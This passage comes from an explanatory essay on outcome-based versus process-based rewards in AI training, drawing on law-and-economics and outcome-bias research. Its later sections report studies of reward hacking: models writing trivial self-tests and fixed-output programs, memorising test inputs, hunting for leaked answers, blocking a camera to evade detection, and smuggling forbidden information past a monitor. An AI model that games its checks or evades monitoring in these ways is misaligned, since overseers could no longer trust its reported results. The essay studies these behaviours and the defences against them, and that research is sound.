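GRPO can impose such a limit even when the reward has none, because it divides by the spread of rewards within a group. Suppose a group contains eight attempts with independent luck, four of which skip the check. Without an accident, each attempt that skips the check gets an advantage of +1 and each of the others gets −1. If one of the attempts that skip the check ends in an accident, its advantage is about −2.65, whether the penalty is 1,000 points or 100,000, because a larger penalty also increases the spread. The other seven attempts each get about +0.38, including the three that skipped the check without an accident.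 The advantages of the four attempts that skipped therefore add up to about −1.5, compared with +4 in a group without an accident. Only about one such group in 2,500 contains an accident, so the program learns to skip the check however long it trains.

Agents with limited resources can have their losses capped for a different reason. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop et al., 2025) studies agents that must stop when their budget runs out and bear no losses beyond it. In one example, an AI assistant has one answer left to give and a budget of 10 points, which represent the user's remaining goodwill. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of gaining 10 points and a 10% chance of losing 20, so it averages 7. A very detailed answer has a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100, so it averages 4.5. But because the assistant can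 lose at most its 10 points, the averages become 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the detailed one, so it gives the detailed answer.

With many rounds left, the same agent becomes cautious, since it would lose all its later rewards if it ran out of goodwill. Jarne Ornia and colleagues tried this on language models with a game that starts with $1. A silver coin always pays $1, while a gold coin is equally likely to win or lose $10, and a player who runs out of money must stop. Over three rounds, three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the gold coin first. If somebody else covers any debt, this maximises the player's expected final balance, at about $6.88 compared with $6.50 for starting with silver. Over ten rounds, all three chose silver. They also chose silver in the short game when the prompt told them to answer without thinking. The researchers present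 this as an illustration, not a statistical test, but it suggests that better reasoning can make a model more likely to exploit a limit on its losses.

### What the law does when people cannot pay

Economists have long studied capped penalties in cases where people cause more damage than they can pay for. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Strict liability makes people pay whenever they cause harm, just as an outcome-based reward penalizes a program whenever it causes harm. Shavell shows that people under this rule may take too little care if their assets are smaller than the harm, and none at all if their assets are small enough.

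A negligence rule makes people pay only if they cause harm and have taken less care than they should. Suppose an accident does 1,000 of damage, and care takes effort worth 20 and reduces the accident's probability from 10% to 5%. Care is worthwhile because it prevents 50 of expected damage. Under strict liability, care saves a person 5% of his assets on average, so he will take it only if he has more than 400. Under negligence, a careful person owes nothing even if an accident happens, so care saves him 10% of his assets on average and he will take it if he has more than 200. Someone with less than 200 will be careless under either rule. This result assumes that care takes effort rather than money. If care costs money, strict liability can produce more care than negligence, according to *On the Judgment Proof Problem*.

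A negligence rule would not help the van program. Checked brakes never fail in the example, so the two rules give the same scores. A negligence rule would also penalize the program only after an accident, and most short runs don't contain one.

The law can avoid that delay by penalising the dangerous act itself. In an example from Shavell's *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003), an act benefits the person who does it by 50 and has a 10% chance of causing 1,000 of harm. A penalty that applies only if harm occurs will deter them only if they have assets of at least 500. A penalty of 100 that is certain to follow the act will deter them if they have at least 50. Garoupa and Obidzinski add that penalties for acts are lower but apply to more people, including those who cause no harm.

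### Charging for the risk

A process-based reward can work like Shavell's penalty for acts. A judge who knows the danger subtracts 10 points whenever the van program skips the check, whatever happens on the trip, so the program scores −9 from the first trip onward. This penalty fits within a floor of −10, whereas a penalty for accidents needed a floor about a thousand times lower.

Penalizing near misses is an intermediate option. Suppose unchecked brakes fail on one trip in 100, and a child is in the way in one of every 100 failures. The other 99 failures are near misses, and an outcome-based reward scores them as complete successes. If the developers instead subtract 1,000 points for every brake failure, the average reward for an unchecked trip is still −9, but the program gets about ten penalties in 1,000 unchecked trips.

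| What the developers penalise | Penalty | Frequency on unchecked trips | Average score for skipping the check | Chance of no penalty in 1,000 unchecked trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −9 | 90% |
| Brake failures | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | −9 | 0.004% |
| Skipping the check | 10 | Every trip | −9 | 0% |

All three rewards favour the same policy in the long run, but the program learns it much sooner from the second and third. But the developers must know more to set those two. To penalise brake failures correctly, they must know how often a failure leads to a death. To penalise skipped checks, they must also know how often unchecked brakes fail.

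The judge's estimate does not have to be exact. Skipping the check is a mistake whenever the probability of an accident is above one in 100,000, so a judge who put it at one in 50,000 would still teach the right policy. One who put it at one in 200,000 would score skipping at +0.5 and teach the wrong policy. Nobody could tell from 1,000 uneventful trips which estimate is more accurate, so the judge needs other evidence, such as repair records or crash tests. Shavell draws a similar conclusion about the law. If the state doesn't know how dangerous it is to leave a live wire exposed, it does better to penalise the resulting harm. But if the state knows that an insecticide causes cancer and its users do not, it may do better to act before anyone uses it.

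### How trained models handle risk

Tests of language models give some evidence of the attitudes to risk that training produces. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) gave 20 models choices between pairs of gambles. The choices of three leading reasoning models correlated at 0.86 or above with those of an ideal agent that always takes the higher expected payoff. For leading conversational models, the correlation was below 0.5. Replacing the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs made little difference to most of the leading reasoning models, but it moved nearly all the open models, including those trained to reason, much further from the ideal.

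Outcome-based reward may not explain the reasoning models' good choices. When Ge and colleagues compared open models after each stage of training, they found no systematic effect from the stage that used verifiable rewards. They suggest that the difference may come from the earlier stage, in which the models imitate examples. The tests also provide little evidence about rare disasters, because a list of 100 payoffs has only a 1% chance of including a loss that happens once in 10,000 trials.

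The locked-chest experiment isolates the effect of outcome-based reward more clearly, because Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues compared each model with itself before and after that training. For a lock that had changed 5% of the time, trying the key again was the better choice after one failure, and switching was better after two. Training reduced the models' probability of switching after one failure from 22% to 10%, and raised it after two failures from 56% to 77%. So the reward moved the models toward the choice with the better prospects, provided they already tried that choice often enough. It did not make them bolder or more cautious in general.

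Models also differ in how much risk they take once they have identified it. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) asked six models and 100 people to rate the risk in drone-flying, medical triage and investment tasks, and then to choose an action. Five of the six models ranked in almost the same order of caution in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the least cautious with drones and the most cautious in the other two. The study doesn't show which part of training produced these attitudes.

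Losses may affect models in other ways. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), five of six models wrote more about winning back their losses when they could vary the size of their bets. What they wrote may not explain how they bet.

Developers can also train an attitude to risk directly. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) reports that further training on multiple-choice questions changed models' risk preferences more stably than prompting did. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) aimed for an agent that would accept a sure $39 in place of an even chance of $100 or nothing, but would refuse $37. They wanted misaligned agents to choose a modest payment for cooperating with people over a small chance of gaining much more by rebelling.

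The researchers wrote a description of a risk-averse character, gave it to one copy of a model, and trained another copy to respond as the first would. When they changed the format of the test questions, the best versions of two Qwen models trained this way chose the target option 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46–57% for models trained on the original test format. The results were less consistent for two Gemma models, and the larger one was too cautious on every question designed to check for the exact degree of risk aversion. All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards to later ones, which the training was not meant to teach.

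## What a process reward measures, and on whose evidence

Developers use the term "process reward" for three different things. One is an estimate of risk, as when a judge subtracts 10 points for a skipped brake check. Another is a check on whether each line of reasoning is true, as when people marked solutions to word problems for Uesato and colleagues. The third is an overseer's approval. Whether a process reward favours the act with the best prospects depends on which of the three it is, and on what the judge knows.

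### Correctness, chance of success and approval

A correctness score records whether a step contains a mistake. A success estimate gives the approximate chance that an attempt will succeed if it continues from a given step. Developers can estimate that chance by stopping a solution partway and having the model finish it many times. If 12 of 16 continuations reach the right answer, the step scores 75%. An approval score records whether an overseer thinks a decision was good at that point, which is what Ought meant by judging actions "in foresight".

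With success estimates, developers don't have to pay people to read every step. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) describes training a model to predict these percentages instead of the usual marks of 0 or 1. *AutoPSV* (2024) does without the extra continuations. It trains a model to predict, from each partial solution, whether the whole solution will be correct. Its main theorem is that, if the training works perfectly, the model's score for a partial solution estimates the chance of success. A step that lowers this score by more than a set amount counts as a mistake.

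In the face-mask problem, the line about "2 days in a day" gets a correctness score of 0. Its success estimate is close to 100%, because a model that has written it will nearly always reach the right answer. A true but useless line, such as "a day has 24 hours", counts as correct and barely changes the success estimate. An overseer might not approve of it, since it doesn't advance the solution.

Correctness scores don't help much in the drug case, because Jill makes no false statement by giving drug A, so there is no mistake to mark. Success estimates and approval can both rank the drugs.

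### A prospectivist's score made from results

In the drug case, each drug's average result, −450 for A and 80 for B, is the equivalent of a success estimate. Like ESPER's labels, these averages have the form of a prospectivist's judgment because they give the value of an act given the record, but they are calculated entirely from results.

The score keeps this form only if the hidden fact varies between continuations. Suppose the developers restart a simulator for each continuation with the same patient, whom A would cure. Every continuation after A ends in a cure, so A scores 100. The score ranks the drugs as an objectivist would, even though A still averages −450 over many simulated patients. This problem seldom arises in mathematics, where the right answer is the same in every continuation.

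A success estimate also depends on which program continues from the step. Ordering the blood test is worth 95 for a program that then gives the right cure. If the current program gives B whatever the test shows, ordering the test only lowers the score by 5 points, to 75.

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) worked out when developers can safely use such estimates as rewards. An action's Q-value is the average total reward if the agent takes that action and then follows some fixed policy. Its advantage is the Q-value minus the average total reward from following the fixed policy straight away. For example, the fixed policy might be to give B whatever happens.

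| Course of treatment | Actual value | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give B at once | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Test, then give the cure | 95 | 75 + 100 = 175 | −5 + 20 = 15 |
| Test twice, then give the cure | 90 | 75 + 75 + 100 = 250 | −5 − 5 + 20 = 10 |

The advantages always add up to 80 less than the actual value, so their totals rank the treatments correctly. The Q-values count the eventual recovery again at every step, so a program that maximised their sum would keep repeating a test whose result it already knew. Jia and colleagues proved that using the advantages of any fixed policy as rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. They also constructed a problem in which training on Q-values gives up at least a third of the highest possible reward, and they note that language model developers widely use Q-values this way.

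The program must still maximise the sum of the scores over the whole treatment. If it maximised only the score for its next step, it would never order the test, which scores −5.

### The equivalence theorem

The main result of Jia and colleagues is about how much data a learner needs. Process data records a reward for each step of an attempt, while outcome data records only the attempt's total reward. Jia and colleagues start with outcome data from many attempts and estimate the step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals. They then fill in the missing rewards with these estimates and apply any method designed for process data.

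The estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out. If one step is worth 10 points less than its estimate and a later one is worth 10 more, the total still matches. But if many attempts reach the same situation by different routes and then continue differently, errors before and after it can't cancel every time. Using this idea, Jia and colleagues proved that the error in a policy's estimated value is at most a constant times

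H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n the number of records, |R| the number of reward functions considered, and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. C measures how well the data cover the policy. It is the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, of how often the policy takes that action in that situation to how often the recorded attempts did.

C can be small even when every full sequence of choices is rare. Suppose an attempt has 20 steps with two options at each, the situation at each step does not depend on earlier choices, and the recorded attempts chose at random. Any particular sequence of 20 choices turns up about once in a million attempts, but each single choice turns up half the time, so C is 2. Jia and colleagues showed that good coverage of single steps is enough for learning from outcomes, and concluded that such learning is statistically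 no harder than learning from process, apart from factors that grow as a power of the number of steps. Researchers had generally assumed that learning from outcomes required good coverage of whole sequences.

This applies to data that has already been collected. An agent that gathers its own data can be worse off. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) describe a two-step problem in which the reward depends on d features. The number of attempts an agent needs grows roughly as d² if it receives a reward for each step, but exponentially in d if it receives only the total. However, they also give an algorithm that learns efficiently from totals under certain assumptions about coverage and about the functions the learner can represent.

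Language models are another awkward case because a model's situation at each word includes everything written so far. Two solutions that differ in their first line never reach the same situation again, so covering single steps amounts to covering whole sequences. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss a popular method for training on human preferences.

The theorem also doesn't settle whether rewarding results and rewarding good decisions teach the same standard. In its setting, a process reward is one step's share of the total, so both kinds of data describe the same reward and have the same best policy by definition. A doctor's approval of a prescription isn't a share of the patient's outcome, so it could favour a different policy, depending on the doctor.

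### Four judges of the same prescription

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, classify the information relevant to evaluating a decision according to who has it. Actor information is known only to the person deciding, judge information only to the person evaluating the decision afterwards, and joint information to both. A prospectivist's verdict depends on the information the actor had, so a judge can go wrong by lacking actor information or by using judge information. A judge can also misread the right information.

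| Judge | Scores for A, B and C | What the program learns |
|---|---|---|
| Has the program's evidence and weighs it correctly | −450, 80, −450 | To give B |
| Has not seen a blood test showing that A is the cure | −450, 80, −450 | To give B, knowing that A would cure |
| Knows which drug cures and approves only that one | 1, 0, 0 or 0, 0, 1 | To give A or C |
| Wrongly believes that A is the cure for 99% of such patients | 89, 80, −989 | To give A |

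The judge who hasn't seen the test result gives the same scores as the first judge, but to a program with better evidence. Each time the program prescribes B, it therefore does 20 points worse than it could have done. If ordering the test lost it 5 points each time, the program would also stop ordering it, because the result never raises its score.

To measure how much a judge can miss in this way, Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk where an agent must check that a customer qualifies before issuing a refund. The test set had 100 flawless runs and 300 with one planted fault each. In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply was identical to the one in the flawless version. A language model that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the flawless versions just as often.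 When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 and none of the flawless runs. Some of the faults were lucky. For example, the agent skipped the check but the customer did qualify for a full refund, so nobody could detect the fault from the reply alone.

The judge who knows which drug cures has too much information to give a process reward. If he approves only the best drug, his approval is a best-act reward. If he scores each prescription by what it did for the patient, his score is an ordinary outcome-based reward. In both cases he is judging the program on facts it didn't have, even if the developers call the score a process reward.

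Developers differ on how much of an agent's run a judge should see. In *What and When to Distill* (2026), a language model reads the whole run. As instructed, it first states whether the run succeeded, then explains what went right or wrong, to guide training. The judge in *Counsel* (2026) sees only what the agent had at each step, and nothing from later steps.

Hindsight can also get into the evidence itself. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) examines medical tests for AI built from hospital discharge summaries, which doctors write once they know the diagnosis. Language models did much better at diagnosing these cases than versions reconstructed from what was known when the patient arrived, though the measured difference is an upper bound on the effect of hindsight. A judge who reads such a summary and tries to ignore the result may still be influenced by information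 that wasn't available when the patient arrived.

If A's true chance of curing is one half, the judge must be badly wrong about the odds to approve of it. In closer cases a small error is enough. If A cures 97% of patients, it is worth 67 on average, less than B. A judge who believes the figure is 99% will value A at 89 and approve, and three patients in every hundred will die. Those deaths will not change the score if it depends only on his approval.

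So only the first judge rewards the prospectivist's act in each case. But even he can judge an act only by the evidence he has noticed. Suppose a line in John's file shows that A is the cure, and both the program and the judge overlook it. The judge will approve of B, although the available evidence favours A. He is right to do so on Zimmerman's revised view, which counts only the evidence an agent has used, but wrong on Zimmerman's earlier view, which counts all the evidence available.

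### Rewarding the reasons an agent gives

A judge often learns about an agent's evidence from the agent's own written reasoning. Suppose the program writes that A cures 99% of patients like John and therefore gives A. If the judge checks only whether the choice follows from the reasons, it will give the program the top score. The choice would be best if the program's stated belief were true, so it meets the belief-relative standard. But the choice is reckless by the evidence-relative standard, because nothing in the record supports the 99% figure.

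This reward makes the program's acts fit its beliefs, but doesn't make those beliefs fit the evidence. A program that tends to give A can raise its score by writing a more favourable figure for A, which can be easier than changing what it gives. The figure may not be what the program believes, in which case its acts fit only its stated beliefs.

The judge can avoid this by checking each claim against the record, but judges don't always do so. Mohammadi also planted four promises in the agent's replies that nothing in the run supported. The model that had caught every skipped check flagged one of these promises each time it appeared, but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs.

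### Judges who know how it turned out

People find it hard to ignore a result even when they think they should. In the first of Baron and Hershey's five experiments, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition that kept him from working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students' average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, though the odds were the same and the students knew them. Across the seven pairs of cases that differed only in the result, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points.

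Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether they should have taken the result into account. Seven said no, though all seven had taken it into account. In a later experiment with 29 people, Baron and Hershey left out the ratings of anyone who thought results should count. The bias remained, and it extended to predictions of how competent the physician would be in future.

The results of options that nobody chose also affected ratings. In another experiment, participants rated a man who took a sure $200 over an 80% chance of $300, this time on a scale from −30 to 30. Their average rating was 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. A judge who rates this way is partly scoring regret, as an objectivist might.

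In the last experiment, 111 students had reason to prefer the *unlucky* decision-maker. They imagined another student choosing between an ordinary pack of cards and a "mystery deck" with an unknown share of red cards. A red card won them $20 each. In one version, the student drew first from the mystery deck and then from the ordinary one. A red card on the first draw was a reason to stay with the mystery deck, so switching was a mistake after a win but sensible after a loss. But after two wins, 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 less.

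In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the first experiment with 692 people online and again reported that knowing the result affects how people rate a decision.

A judge can have good reason to consider the result. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result may suggest that the person deciding knew of a danger the judge didn't, and that results can help correct estimates of the odds for similar decisions later. They ruled out both by giving participants all the relevant information. A judge in AI training seldom has that much, so some attention to results is reasonable. But a judge with this bias would judge the van program's skipped brake check leniently after 9,999 of every 10,000 trips, because nothing had gone wrong.

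Language models can make similar mistakes. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among the biases of language-model judges, meaning that they may ignore errors in the reasoning and look only at whether the final result is correct. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested something closer to outcome bias. Some agents write lessons after each task and read them before the next one. Nakayashiki gave 11 language models the record of an agent that had chosen the more reliable of two tools, but the chosen tool had failed by chance. Each model wrote a lesson from the record. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson, along with a log of at least 180 past runs of each tool, and chose a tool for the next run.

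The models chose the less reliable tool in 11.6% of cases after reading these lessons, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. Most of the effect came from cases with no statement in the log that failures were independent. In those cases it could be reasonable to suspect that the tool had just broken, though the lesson added no evidence of this. The effect was clear in six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. It was less than 10 percentage points in the five Claude and GPT models. Lessons from a lucky success with the worse tool had almost no such effect.

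Nakayashiki also told the models to judge the decision only by what was known beforehand, which reduced the 11.6% to 7.5%. Replacing the separate instructions for successes and failures with a single one that let the models say no change was needed reduced it to 3.1%. Like Baron and Hershey's students, the models still gave the result some weight when they should have given it none.

### Scoring execution and success separately

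Developers can also ask the judge for separate verdicts on process and outcome, so that it can record the result outside the process score. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built such a judge at Microsoft Research for agents that operate websites. Their Universal Verifier first writes a list of criteria from the task alone. It then reads the agent's actions and screenshots and awards points for each criterion. The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned. The outcome label is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

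Suppose a user asks an agent to put a product in a shopping cart. The agent finds the right product, but the site requires a login that the user hasn't supplied. If the agent reports this clearly, it gets full process credit but fails on outcome. The verifier treats sold-out items and closed businesses the same way, but it deducts process points for avoidable mistakes, such as choosing the wrong product or giving up after one attempt. The two verdicts often differ. An agent based on GPT-5 passed 63.5% of one set of about 600 tasks on process and 39.9% on outcome.

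The process score is better at protecting agents from blame for bad luck than at identifying successes that came from good luck. In the scenarios that Rosset and colleagues use to explain the scores, the process and outcome verdicts differ only when something outside the agent's control blocks it. None of the scenarios describes an agent that decides badly but succeeds by luck, as Jill does when she pulls the right drug from under the cloth.

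The verifier judges each step by the information the agent had at the time, which sometimes includes the agent's own earlier mistakes. In one task, an agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest surname and report his net worth. It picked Timberlake, though Kirkpatrick is longer, and looked up Timberlake's net worth. The verifier deducted points for the wrong name but none for the search that followed. It applied something like the belief-relative standard to the search and a stricter one to the mistaken belief behind it. This avoids rewarding stated reasons alone and unfairly penalizing one mistake twice.

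Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier with human annotators on two sets of runs.

| Runs | Verdict | Agreement with people | Failures it passed | Successes it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140, labelled by in-house experts | Process | 81% | 4% | 24% |
| 140, labelled by in-house experts | Outcome | 81% | 1% | 32% |
| 106, labelled by outside annotators | Process | 78% | 20% | 29% |
| 106, labelled by outside annotators | Outcome | 88% | 8% | 31% |

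Two earlier verifiers agreed with the outcome labels 67% and 72% of the time on the first set, and 48% and 64% on the second. The 88% figure somewhat overstates the agreement, because the outside annotators gave those labels after reading the verifier's verdict. Before they read it, agreement was 79% on outcome and 74% on process.

The annotators also agreed with each other less often about process (73%) than about outcome (80%), and Rosset and colleagues conclude that judging process is inherently more subjective. Some annotators showed the reverse of outcome bias, letting a good process sway their judgment of the outcome. One described a task in which the agent searched for the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met certain conditions. The agent had set all the right filters, so the annotator trusted its answer until the verifier flagged a cheaper car in the same results.

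## How agents game results, and what judging by foresight prevents

In the example so far, the developers who scored the prescribing program by results always knew what happened to each patient. In practice, developers score a record of the result, such as a nurse's note or a test report, and an agent that acts over several steps can often influence that record. An outcome-based reward then favours the act that leads to the best record, which may be neither the act that is in fact best nor the one with the best prospects.

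### How harmless steps add up to a hack

Suppose that for each patient like John, the program first chooses how the clinic will follow up and then prescribes a drug. The clinic can have a nurse phone, which always reveals what happened, or it can give the patient a form to send back. The developers assume that anyone who doesn't return the form has recovered. Patients with partial relief always return it, but dead patients don't, so the developers score them as cures.

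| Follow-up | Average score for giving B | Average score for giving A |
|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 80 | −450 |
| Form | 80 | 100 |

Sending a form does no harm if the program then gives B, and giving A earns a terrible score if a nurse is going to phone. But the program can get 100 points per patient by sending the form and then giving A, even though A kills half the patients. Ordinary training will teach it to do this, even if it doesn't understand why sending the form raises the score, because the algorithm credits the first choice with the score that eventually follows.

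*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking. A single-step hack gets a high reward for one undesired action, whereas a multi-step hack gets a high total reward for an undesired strategy, at least two of whose steps are needed together and would not be enough alone. Long hacks are harder to catch, partly because early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones. A reviewer who looked only at the choice of a form would see a sensible way to save a nurse's time.

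Developers usually respond to reward hacking by changing the reward once they notice it. Here they could phone everyone who doesn't reply. But they would first have to suspect a problem, and their records would show a perfect cure rate.

### Result-gaming by current models

Frontier models already try to game results in tests. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 programs, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests that checked each feature separately. The researchers withheld other tests that combined the same features, as a real user would, without adding new requirements. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The gap was smaller for stronger models and tended to widen with program size. At the 90th percentile, it grew by about 27 percentage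 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code.

Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is probably too broad. One agent plainly cheated by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. Others built features that worked separately but not together, which could show a lack of skill rather than cheating, especially as the weaker models had larger gaps.

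*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models took improper shortcuts in tasks they could have done honestly. The rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model. DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model but learned mainly from examples, had a rate of 0.6%. This suggests that reinforcement learning increases result-gaming, though the two models' training also differed in other ways. Making the test environment harder to exploit cut the rate by 88% without reducing the models' success at the tasks.

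The tendency seems strongest when honest work is difficult. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that on hard coding problems nearly every frontier model tried to find the answer instead of working it out, even though the answer wasn't available. Gui attributes this to training environments where answers did leak and models earned rewards by looking for them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for the evaluator METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the OpenAI agents that attacked the platform Hugging Face during a security test seemed to do so mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answer keys.

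The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes part of the problem to rewards that depend only on the final result of a long task. For agents, it lists remedies including rewarding individual steps and a method called MONA. Experiments on MONA show that rewarding individual steps is not enough by itself.

### Looking one step ahead

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) for agents whose plans may become too complicated for people to evaluate. The training algorithm optimizes only one step ahead, and an overseer provides the foresight by judging how useful each action is likely to be later.

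Let x be the agent's situation and a its action. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action that maximises

r(x, a) + E[the sum of the rewards at all later steps]

where r(x, a) is the reward for the current step. Developers sometimes give later rewards less weight. MONA trains the agent to maximise

r_I(x, a) + r_A(x, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, meaning the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. The overseer gives this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

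Jill's blood test shows how an agent trained with MONA can still plan ahead. Ordering the test has an immediate reward of −5, but an overseer who expects the agent to use the result well adds 100 for the future cure, for a total of 95. Giving B at once scores 80, so the agent orders the test. Once it knows the result, giving the cure scores 100 and repeating the test scores 95, so it gives the cure. MONA never adds scores across steps, so it avoids the endless testing that a sum of Q-values would reward.

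In the follow-up example, suppose the overseer scores the phone call one point higher than the form because a call is more reliable. The program then chooses the phone call. With a nurse due to phone, B scores 80 and A scores −450. The program could have earned 100 points by sending a form and giving A, but those points don't affect its first choice. The overseer doesn't need to know that the form makes a hack possible.

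Farquhar and colleagues state this difference as a theorem about what an agent has an incentive to control. An agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect that thing and, through it, a reward the agent is maximising. Under ordinary training, each action affects the next situation, which affects the one after it, and every situation affects a reward the agent is maximising. The agent therefore has an incentive to control all later situations and rewards. Under MONA, it has an incentive to control only the immediate effect of its action, the immediate reward and the approval.

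Even if the theorem holds, the agent still has a reason to make the overseer expect good results, whether or not they will follow. The theorem also covers only the incentives that training creates, so it doesn't guarantee how an agent will behave. An action that looks good to the overseer might by chance set up a hack, or the agent might have picked up a goal from another part of its training and pursue it over many steps. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, but think an agent is much less likely to stumble on a multi-step hack than to find one when training rewards it for doing so.

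### Models that write their own tests

Farquhar and colleagues tried MONA on a coding task with the same structure as the follow-up example. The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash read a simple programming problem and wrote ten tests, each with an input and the output a correct program should give. It then wrote the program, and its score depended on the share of its own tests that the program passed. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but had no instructions about how much of the problem they should cover. The score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the program.

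The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and trained the model ten times with each method. They told it to act as a bad programmer because it was already too good at such problems to improve much. Ordinary training and MONA used the same scores and differed only in that ordinary training also credited the tests with the program's later score.

After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list of numbers, it wrote a test using a list already in order, and then a program that returned any list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. Later, the ordinary model settled on programs that always returned one fixed value. It received more reward in training than the MONA model, but did much worse on good tests the researchers had kept back.

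The ordinary model hacked even though a judge had scored its intermediate step. Giving a process-based reward at each step therefore doesn't prevent a multi-step hack if the algorithm still adds up the rewards across steps. The agent then learns a process that looks acceptable and also leads to a high score later.

For MONA to discourage trivial tests in this experiment, the judge had to prefer good tests at least slightly. In an interview with David Lindner, one of the researchers, Filan (2025) pointed out that trivial tests are correct, so a judge that scored only correctness would rate them as highly as thorough ones. MONA would then give the model no reason to avoid them. Lindner agreed but thought the model would be unlikely to start writing them. He suspected that the judge had slightly favoured thorough tests despite its instructions, as a human judge probably would. The team had not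 run a version that rewarded only correctness.

In the clinic example, too, the program may send forms by chance if the overseer is indifferent between the phone call and the form. Once it has sent one, giving A earns 100 and giving B earns 80, and MONA doesn't prevent the program from learning to give A because the hack now takes a single step.

### An agent that can block the camera

Another experiment used a simple game to study longer plans. An agent on a four-by-four grid earns 1 point for each box that it pushes into a hole, and loses 0.01 points per step. The game ends when a camera detects a box going into the hole. The designers want the agent to push in one box. But it can first block the camera with a box and then get both boxes into the hole. The intended solution earns 0.90 points if it takes 10 steps, and the hack earns 1.80 if it takes 20.

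To produce the approval, Farquhar and colleagues worked out the best policy for a corrected reward, which gave 1 point for the first box and subtracted 1 point for the second. They then scored each action by how well that policy could do afterwards. With this approval, an agent that looked one step ahead pushed in a single box, while agents that looked further ahead learned to block the camera.

The researchers next added random errors to the approval, as an imperfect overseer might. Agents that looked only one step ahead then failed at the task more often. Letting them look a little further ahead restored their performance without causing hacking, even when the errors were large. When they looked too far ahead, they hacked again. The agent could safely look further ahead when it needed several boxes to block the camera. Developers of a real agent would seldom know how many steps the shortest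 hack takes, so they would have to guess cautiously how far ahead it can safely look.

Another test started with a neural network that always blocked the camera. After training with MONA, it stopped blocking the camera and pushed in one box, so the method can remove a hack that an agent has already learned as well as keep an agent from discovering one.

In a third experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then used the summaries to decide on them. Under ordinary training, it learned to pass itself information that the summaries were supposed to leave out, and a monitor failed to notice. The model did not learn to do this under MONA.

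### When approval comes from results

The loan task's most important finding for process-based rewards is that hacking returned when Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgment of each summary with a calculation. They gave the summary to a fixed copy of the model, let that copy make the decision, and used the resulting score as the approval. The model being trained still optimized only one step ahead, but it learned to write summaries that led the fixed copy to use the forbidden information.

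The follow-up example shows how this happens. Suppose the developers score each type of follow-up by letting a fixed copy of the program prescribe, and the copy prescribes A and B equally often. The form scores ½ × 100 + ½ × 80 = 90, and the phone call scores ½ × (−450) + ½ × 80 = −185. This calculation favours the form by 275 points because it includes the deaths that the developers recorded as cures, whereas a human overseer might rate the two about equally.

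Step scores estimated from the results of rollouts have the same weakness. Averaging the results can reduce the effect of luck, but any measurement error that an agent can exploit carries over to the step scores. Averaging more results doesn't remove the error, because it is the same every time. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues exclude several popular ways of generating step scores automatically.

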